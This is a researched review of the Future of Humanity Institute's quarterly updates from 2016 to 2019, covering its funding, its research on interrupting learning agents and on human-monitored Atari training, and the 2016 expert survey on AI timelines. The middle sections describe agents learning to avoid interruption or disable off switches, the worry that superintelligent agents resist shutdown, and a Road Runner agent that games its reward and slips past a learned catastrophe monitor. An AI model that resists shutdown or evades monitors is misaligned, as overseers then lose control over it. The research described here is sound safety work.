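# What the Future of Humanity Institute's Quarterly Updates Reported on AI, 2016–2019

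## The institute and its quarterly updates

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from the futurist and philanthropist James Martin, and directed it until it closed in 2024. Its philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists studied humanity's prospects, above all existential risks, which are events that could end the human species or permanently destroy its potential.

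From 2016, FHI posted short updates on its website about once a quarter, listing its papers, talks, hires, workshops and dealings with governments. Few people studied the dangers of advanced AI at the time. According to Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, almost all work on AI safety in 2014 took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The field then grew quickly, and the updates record FHI's work during part of that growth.

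FHI worked on other subjects before AI. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff spent much of their early effort on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union project paid for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and its income rose after the book's success. By the end of 2016 it had about 24 people, a third more than a year before, according to its *Annual Review 2016*, which included research associates and support staff in the count.

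### The four research areas

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) divided its work into four areas in its update for the first quarter of 2017 and kept those areas for the rest of the year.

- Macrostrategy was the study of which "crucial considerations" shape what is at stake for the future of humanity. A crucial consideration, in Bostrom's usage, is an idea that would overturn one's priorities if it proved correct.
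- AI safety was research on computer science techniques for building safer AI systems.
- AI strategy was the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI.
- Biorisk was work with institutions around the world to reduce the risk from especially dangerous pathogens.

FHI's AI safety work included a method for interrupting a learning program without teaching it to avoid interruption, while its AI strategy work included a paper on whether AI developers should publish their research openly. FHI separated AI strategy from macrostrategy much less strictly. The first two updates of 2017 put the researchers in both areas under a single heading, and Bostrom worked on both.

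### The issues and their form

Regular reporting had a precedent at FHI. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four progress reports between April 2006 and April 2007, the first three of them under the title "Bimonthly Progress Report", and then longer reports on achievements up to 2010. Rice found no report of that longer kind for 2011 to 2015. The quarterly updates began the year after. Six have turned up:

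| Update | Months covered | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | April–June 2016 | Highlights |
| Autumn 2016 | July–September 2016 | Summary only; no full text found |
| First quarter 2017 | January–March 2017 | Main outputs, then an entry for each researcher, by area |
| Second quarter 2017 | April–June 2017 | The same, with staff changes and recruitment |
| Autumn 2017 | July–September 2017 | Main outputs, then an entry for each researcher, in one list |
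| Winter 2017 | October–December 2017 (posted January 2018) | Highlights |

In its summer 2016 issue, which is about a page long, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) highlighted a talk by Bostrom at the Bank of England, two workshops on AI and existential risk, evidence its staff gave to committees of the UK and European parliaments, a paper with the AI company DeepMind, and several new appointments. The issue does not mention most of the staff. For autumn 2016 there is only the summary on the institute's news page, which mentions three new papers, several conferences, the hiring of the philosopher William MacAskill, four interns and a summer research fellow.

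No update for the last quarter of 2016 has turned up, but the annual review, which Rice dates to 25 January 2017, covers those months. In December, for example, FHI held a workshop on AI safety and blockchain, and Bostrom and two colleagues released a working paper on policy for machine superintelligence. Unlike most of the updates, the review also includes plans. FHI intended to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus in 2017", to recruit a specialist in international relations, and to study scenarios in which advanced AI arrives unexpectedly soon.

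The format changed in the first-quarter update of 2017, in which FHI briefly explained each main paper, described its workshops, and reported on eleven researchers individually, including what they had drafted, submitted or only begun. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) followed the same plan and added paragraphs on arrivals, departures and new office space. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reposted it on 6 July as *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)*. By autumn the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) had dropped the grouping by area and the paragraph on funding, and printed seventeen personal entries, from the director to an intern and a doctoral student who had just arrived.

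In the winter issue, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) returned to highlights: the launch of its Governance of AI Program, a United Nations meeting on biological weapons, a machine learning conference, a few publications and some vacancies. It dropped the personal entries, so readers could no longer see what individual researchers were working on.

Searches found no issue later than January 2018, though FHI may have written one. The items just above the winter update on FHI's news page are research reports and job advertisements, and Rice lists no annual review after the one for 2016. Some of the reporting moved to the governance group, which issued its own *GovAI Annual Report 2018*.

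### The updates as evidence

FHI wrote the updates and chose what went in them, and its readers included donors and possible recruits. In the four issues for 2017, it reported staff departures but no rejected papers, abandoned projects or failed grant applications, though an institute of its size surely had some. The updates are therefore good evidence that an event took place, but poor evidence of how much FHI's efforts achieved on average.

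Some entries are also much easier for an outsider to check than others. In the autumn 2017 issue, FHI wrote that on 11 September Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had addressed the UK parliament's all-party group on AI. That entry gives a name, a body and a date to check. FHI also wrote in that issue that Bostrom was "advising some key actors in the AI space", and a quarter earlier it had used almost the same words about AI policy. It named none of these actors and described neither the advice nor its effect. Advisers often have good reason to be discreet, but outsiders can't check such an entry, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of influence.

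A third kind of entry combines a fact that readers can check with a claim about its cause that they can't. FHI reported in autumn 2017 that Finland's president had told the UN General Assembly how important international work against biological risks was, "following FHI's advice on the subject area". The speech is public, but it doesn't show whether the president would have left the passage out without FHI. The claim is plausible, because FHI had worked with the Finnish government on a report about existential risk.

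Counting entries is risky too, because one piece of work may appear several times. Brundage's co-authored survey of deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with large neural networks) appears in three consecutive issues. FHI also defined its own work broadly. It listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among its achievements for summer 2016 because one co-author, Paul Christiano, was an FHI research associate. He had joined the AI company OpenAI as an intern.

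The updates are more useful for dating work that took years, because they record stages that a list of publications would leave out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was "laying the groundwork" for a book on existential risk in early 2017 and spending most of his time on it by the autumn. It came out in 2020 as *The Precipice*.

### Money and outside opinion

Funding is the part of the updates that can best be checked against other documents. In the first-quarter issue of 2017, FHI announced a grant of roughly £1.7m from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker. The sum combines two awards, £1,620,452 for general support and £88,922 to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist. Rice dates the second award to September 2016, so FHI's statement that it had received the whole amount "this quarter" was slightly imprecise.

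FHI expected to spend about £1.3m in 2017. With three more hires and no further growth, it thought its funds and pledges would last until early 2020. Any extra money would probably go to machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy, which suggests the institute was moving further toward AI work.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to add £1m of the larger grant to its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Most of FHI's income at the time came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly. With a year's costs in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear whether a grant application had succeeded.

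The case for the grant rested heavily on Bostrom. Nick Beckstead, who investigated it for Open Philanthropy, thought Bostrom was a particularly original thinker and that his book *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of risks from advanced AI so far. Beckstead also valued the breadth of FHI's researchers, their sympathy with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and FHI's collaboration with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions.

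Its reservations were specific:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist, and might have chosen or carried out projects better with more guidance.
- Bostrom accounted for a substantial part of FHI's most important work, and his own research already had funding. Further money might therefore buy much less than the earlier money had.
- FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
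- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could cost it credibility or lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy hoped that recent hires would help.

Open Philanthropy published these serious doubts alongside the grant, which makes its praise easier to trust. Still, the assessment was not fully independent. Rice dates Beckstead's research fellowship at FHI to 2013 and 2014, and FHI staff reviewed the page before it went online. Open Philanthropy also listed questions for later, beginning with which new staff FHI had hired and what they had produced. The personal entries that FHI introduced that same quarter answer that question fairly well, though it is unknown whether FHI had the funder in mind.

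The next award was far larger, at up to £13,428,434 over three years, with part of it conditional on successful hiring, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). Spread evenly, that would come to almost £4.5m a year, more than three times what FHI had planned to spend in 2017. The biggest shares were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, and for keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. The university announced the gift that October at a slightly lower figure. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6m was firmly committed from the start, and the money would also pay for up to eight graduate scholarships. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which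 FHI belonged.

There are fewer opinions from people who were not funding FHI on this scale. One private donor published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations for other donors, and judged them almost entirely by their papers, reasoning that outsiders cannot assess workshops or private advice. In 2017 FHI asked to be left out. The donor agreed, with regret, and made no recommendation, but called the year's list of publications impressive. The donor praised one of them, *Trial without Error*, mainly for concluding that its own safety method would not scale. FHI's autumn 2017 update gives the paper's title, its subject and a link to the press coverage, but omits that conclusion.

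The same reviewer was still favourable in 2019 and called two FHI papers from that year "excellent", one on economic growth and existential risk and the other on limiting the harm when an AI system pursues a badly specified goal. But the reviewer doubted that FHI's papers on international AI standards and on contract law would help much with the long-term problem. The reviewer also thought that FHI seemed shorter of talent than of money.

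Sandberg's account largely agrees, but he says the shortage was in the university's capacity to hire. FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, yet much of the 2018 award remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether.

That freeze, which also covered fundraising, began in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg attributes the closure to a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", in which slow, rigid university rules clashed with FHI's fast, flexible way of working. He was a member of the institute for most of its existence, and he warns that his report is not unbiased.

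## Technical safety research reported in 2016 and 2017

Three of the technical papers FHI featured in its updates for 2016 and 2017 deal with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions bring the most reward. All three are about people intervening while the agent is still learning.

A hypothetical warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Nobody tells it which job is better, but it learns to prefer carrying by trying both. Researchers call the robot's current situation its state, and its rule for choosing actions its policy. Many agents keep a table of estimates, written Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if they take action a in state s. Later rewards count for less in this total. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor γ, which is below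 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

### Interruptions that do not bias learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI used this robot to show how human intervention can distort learning. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is now 0.5 (1 half the time and 0 the other half), less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though its owners still want the boxes carried in and gave it the right rewards. For the same reason, an agent that can reach its own off switch might learn to disable it. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience doesn't solve the problem, because that can introduce another bias.

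Rescuing an agent during training can also mislead it. In its announcement of the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth and put back in place whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

Orseau and Armstrong treated the shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the robot follows an "interruption policy", such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, in place of its own policy. A function I gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and a number θ caps that probability. At each step the robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own.

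The cap is needed because constant interruption would prevent exploration. If operators stopped the robot at the door every time, it would never learn the value of carrying boxes. So θ, the probability that the robot obeys once someone has pressed the button, starts below 1 and rises towards 1 as the robot learns.

An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any function I and any interruption policy, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the agent learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The strong version of this definition requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable reward to shrink to zero in the long run, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time.

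Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the old estimate, and the maximum is over every action a′ open to the agent in s′. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs in one term. In place of the best next action it uses b, the action that the agent really takes next:

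Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, b))

In a made-up example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the robot's estimates are 0.9 for going outside, 1 for carrying a box once there and 0 for stopping. The robot goes outside, which earns no reward in itself, but it starts to rain and an operator makes the robot stop. Q-learning leaves the estimate for going outside at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9, because the robot could have carried a box. Sarsa lowers it to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45, because the robot stopped.

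Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second state, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to accept 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. Once the chance of interruption reaches one half, moving is worth less than 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first state to avoid the one where people interrupt it. A small change to the algorithm, called "Safe Sarsa", fixes this by updating the estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

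The proofs need strong assumptions. The number of states must be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that can break itself beyond repair. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite sum. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy settles on the actions with the highest estimates. One schedule that allows this sets θ to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore the button at about one step in fourteen after a million steps. A smaller c makes it ignore the button less often but slows its exploration. The proofs also assume that the designers chose the right rewards, so they offer no protection against an agent with a bad goal.

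Orseau and Armstrong also considered an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a program can describe. They proved that, with minor changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry, raised by Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Such resistance is therefore not inevitable, but the proof is weak evidence about the agents that companies build. The paper left open whether the result extends to methods that search directly for a good policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one in which the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. It classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible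 in their standard form, though a simple change is sometimes enough to make them so.

In its summer 2016 update, the Future of Humanity Institute counted over 100 media articles mentioning the paper. MIRI, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, called the coverage "often hyperbolic" (MIRI, 2016).

### A program between the agent and its environment

Safe interruptibility depends on the learning algorithm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of human guidance meant to work with any algorithm. A piece of software called the protocol program sits between the agent and its environment, and all actions, states and rewards pass through it. A human adviser can change any of these without looking inside the agent, and the agent receives no sign that anyone has intervened.

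This arrangement covers several older techniques, such as adjusting rewards or keeping the agent in a simulation until a person judges it ready. The most important technique for safety is action pruning, or blocking bad actions. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program keeps it in place and reports a reward of −200 or worse, so the agent learns to avoid the lava without ever falling in.

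A person who knew exactly which actions were bad could block them all. Abel and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a person with only approximate knowledge. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's value is off by at most β. In each state, the program allows every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest and blocks the rest.

If β is 5 and the estimates for three actions are 100, 92 and 85, the program allows the first two and blocks the third. The action estimated at 92 could be the best, because it might be worth 97 and the one estimated at 100 only 95. The action estimated at 85 can't be the best, because it is worth at most 90. The rule therefore never blocks the best action, but it can allow a poor one. An action estimated at 90 might be worth 85 when the best is worth 105, and that gap of 20, or 4β, is the largest possible.

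Abel and colleagues state the same bound for the agent's total future reward, but their proof supports it only for a single choice followed by optimal ones. An agent that makes the worst available choice at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is ten times that bound when γ is 0.9.

The experiments were small, and no human took part. In Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, a program kept the paddle from breaking a speed limit. An agent without this help eventually learned to respect the limit, but its total reward over 400,000 actions was about five times worse than with it. In a taxi game, agents learned faster when the program stopped them from dropping a passenger anywhere but at the destination.

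For large environments, where nobody can list every bad action, an appendix proposed training a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to imitate the person's blocking decisions and eventually replace the person. The likely difficulties it listed were that the person might have to watch for a very long time, and that the classifier would have to catch every catastrophe even as the agent's behaviour changed.

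### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built such a system and ran into both difficulties. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because an agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar.

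In their scheme, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers train a neural network called the Blocker on the recorded decisions, setting it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then takes over from the person and monitors the agent for 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

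William Saunders and Girish Sastry served as the overseers themselves. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they and their colleagues chose certain game outcomes to treat as catastrophes. They picked only outcomes that an overseer can avert at the last moment, which makes the test easier than preventing many real dangers would be.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under oversight |
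|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the agent mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and the agent played well |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but at that rate an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames of play.

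The researchers also tried penalties alone. Large penalties without blocking made an agent cause far fewer catastrophes, but didn't eliminate them. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers turned off both its learning and its randomness. This is good evidence that the Blocker has to stay in place permanently. At least in Pong, the Blocker was reliable enough for that. It stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not encountered before, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

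Road Runner was harder because an agent can raise its score by dying. The player is a bird that runs from a coyote, and an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

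Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But they found the gap only because the agent had already died from it many times, which would be too late in a real setting.

They estimated the human labour by multiplying the time a person needs per frame, the number of frames per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes came as often as every 166 frames only because the agent was untrained. If it had already learned elsewhere to avoid the forbidden zone, it would have attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same training set would have taken 110 days. This kind of supervision therefore takes much more human time when the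 agent is already careful. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, a person would have to watch for at least a year.

The paper suggests several ways to reduce the time a person must spend supervising the agent, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while the person is watching, or using a system that calls the person only when the agent nears danger or unfamiliar territory. The second idea doesn't remove the problem, because the system that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

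### The researchers and DeepMind

Owain Evans, an FHI research fellow who also worked on the 2017 survey of AI researchers, co-wrote both papers on human intervention. Interns did much of the work. David Abel was an FHI intern in 2016, and Sastry, Saunders and Neal Jean joined in the second quarter of 2017. FHI reported in that quarter's update that Evans's team had completed the paper on human intervention. By autumn, according to FHI, Evans had begun a new project with Jean, Sastry, Ryan Carey and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had co-written both papers. Carey continued to work on the subject. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed three earlier algorithms for keeping AI systems under human control and proposed a new one.

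Besides collaborating on the paper on interruptions, researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind met weekly and held monthly seminars on technical safety, alternating between Oxford and London, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*. At one seminar, Orseau presented work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of a paper from the group of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The monthly seminars continued into 2017, when Armstrong had several further projects with DeepMind researchers.

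FHI also lost a researcher, Jan Leike, to its partner DeepMind. It announced the hiring of Leike, a specialist in reinforcement learning theory, in the summer of 2016, but by the time of the annual review he had moved to DeepMind, though he remained an FHI research associate. He had won a best student paper award that year for work with Orseau and two others, and he later led DeepMind's agent alignment team, as the Future of Life Institute noted when it interviewed him. His departure was a setback for FHI, whose limited skill in machine learning had worried Open Philanthropy, but it may have benefited the field, since he kept working on safety at a company that was building advanced systems.

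FHI and MIRI co-hosted a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley in 2016. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), Evans, Armstrong and others helped to develop test environments there for problems such as interruptibility.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI will take the form of an agent with its own goals, as much of this research assumed. In 2016 he was studying how AI might safely speed up its own development by automating research. In the first quarter of 2017, FHI reported that he was drafting a "limited-circulation set of documents". A quarter later he was working towards a publication about "AI services", and in the autumn he was due to present the material to DeepMind.

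Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report published in January 2019, claims that AI development is heading towards a broad collection of services that could together perform any task at a superhuman level, without any single superintelligent agent. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

The argument starts from current AI systems, which perform particular tasks such as translation. AI research also consists of tasks, so developers can automate it step by step. AI would then improve AI faster and faster, but across many separate tools rather than inside one program that rewrites itself. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services on demand. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) writes that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI" (artificial general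 intelligence). Agents would still exist as one kind of product among many, but powerful AI services would already be available to help control them when they arrived.

Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, enable addictive applications and help someone build a dangerous agent. He also thought that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services needed further study. This matters because services that pass work to one another over long periods might behave like the single agent that the model does without. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post based on conversations with Drexler, called the ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions.

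Four years later, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which take actions such as running code, meet few of the conditions in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, not Q-learning, and the agents never visit every state infinitely often. A language model's training data also includes text about off switches, so the model may form expectations about shutdown before anyone has interrupted it. The proofs cover only what an agent learns from the interruptions themselves.

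The protocol program carries over more easily because it requires no knowledge of the agent's inner workings. A developer can put a similar filter between a language model and its tools. Robotics researchers have continued to study learning from human intervention. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites both of Evans's papers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person stays ready to take over. According to *UniIntervene++*, most earlier systems still relied on a human operator to watch and decide when to intervene, so the labour problem of 2017 remained.

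These robot studies don't test language models, so any lesson for language models is an inference. The failure in Road Runner is probably the most relevant. If developers train a language model against a filter, the model may learn harmful actions that the filter misses, particularly if they earn a high reward.

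## The 2017 survey of AI researchers

Owain Evans, who led the work on human intervention, also co-wrote the most widely discussed paper in the updates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported when several hundred machine learning researchers expected AI to reach various milestones, and what they thought would follow. Katja Grace, the lead author, worked at both FHI and AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. Two other authors, Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, were political scientists at Yale, and Dafoe also had a post at FHI.

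FHI had run a similar survey in 2012 and 2013, when Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching people in most professions by 2040 to 2050. Only 170 people answered. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that 72 of them came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose members had chosen to work on that goal, and that only 29 were leading AI researchers by citations.

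### The design

Grace and her co-authors set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rather than choosing experts themselves. They contacted 1,634 of these researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The survey took about 12 minutes, respondents were paid, and the invitation did not mention the survey's subject. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so some forecasts for single tasks are based on as few as 24 answers.

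The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which only requires a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". In later surveys, Grace also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

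In half the answers, respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. In the other half, respondents gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability rising over time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year.

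The date at which this average reaches 50% need not match any researcher's own forecast. If one researcher sees a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 and another sees a 10% chance, the average for 2061 is 50%. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the choice of curve and the choice of average are both judgement calls.

### The headline and the other results

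In its update for the second quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute reported "significant uncertainty" and gave one number from the survey, a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years (by 2061). It omitted most of the details that make that number hard to interpret.

Forecasts differed sharply by the region where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, and those who studied in North America within 74. The gap between China and the United States was wider, at 28 years against 76. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. The paper does not explain the regional gap. It was much smaller for some specific jobs, at less than half a year for truck drivers and about ten years for surgeons.

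FHI also left out the answers about consequences, which is a little surprising for an institute that studied existential risk. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give research on reducing AI risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. The survey also included an argument by Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

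### One event with two dates

A smaller group of respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave it a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

The two answers are inconsistent. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task can also do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecast for it was 77 years later. Respondents were assigned to the two questions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer even though the substance stays the same. People may picture a list of technical problems when they think about "tasks" but the whole of a surgeon's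 or teacher's work when they think about "occupations".

The gap reappeared in both later surveys that Grace led, and it never fell below sixty years. She and her new co-authors said they could not explain it. They noted that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about labour came after several others about particular jobs. Either might account for some of the gap.

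The answers also depended on whether people were asked for dates or probabilities. In 2016, people who named years for fixed probabilities expected high-level machine intelligence roughly 30% sooner than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knew which format gives better forecasts, so the researchers averaged them to get the figure of 45 years, which also depends on asking about tasks. In 2023, the first format produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34.

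Readers can easily lose track of such distinctions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the gap between the two questions but mistakenly applies Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is easier to meet, to Grace's results.

### Objections

Nearly four in five of the researchers Grace contacted did not reply, and those who did may have held unusual views. To test this, she and her colleagues gathered public information on respondents and on 399 people who had not responded. They called the differences small, which seems an understatement. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field against 8.6, and the share of women among them was almost twice as high. A better defence is that respondents' citations and seniority did not predict their forecasts of when high-level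 machine intelligence would arrive. Grace and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out bias from something they had not measured, such as prior interest in the subject.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, gave evidence on that point. Grace looked at respondents to the 2023 survey who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that the 5% figure wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond, though it doesn't settle whether the forecast dates are biased.

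Machine learning was also only one part of AI. In his survey, Walsh asked a wider range of experts an almost identical question. The median date they gave for an even chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

The most serious objection is that experts may be bad at forecasting. Grace and colleagues cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. They replied that progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods even when single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than one picked at random. Both points are generally true, but averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, not those caused by a mistaken assumption that most researchers share. The framing effects also suggest that many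 respondents had no settled estimate.

FHI warned that such surveys "are not necessarily accurate forecasts, though they do reflect the current state of opinion". Grace later defended the survey. She saw little reason to think the numbers were highly reliable, but she argued that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it.

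### Reception and later surveys

*New Scientist*, *MIT Technology Review* and several leading newspapers covered the results, according to FHI. Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed academic papers of 2017 in all fields. FHI reported the ranking in its winter update and called the work "the FHI paper", though two of the five authors held no position at the institute. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2018.

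Three follow-up surveys have appeared. Zhang led one, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), and her team also questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. These respondents' even-odds date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2024, covers the other two surveys.

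| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
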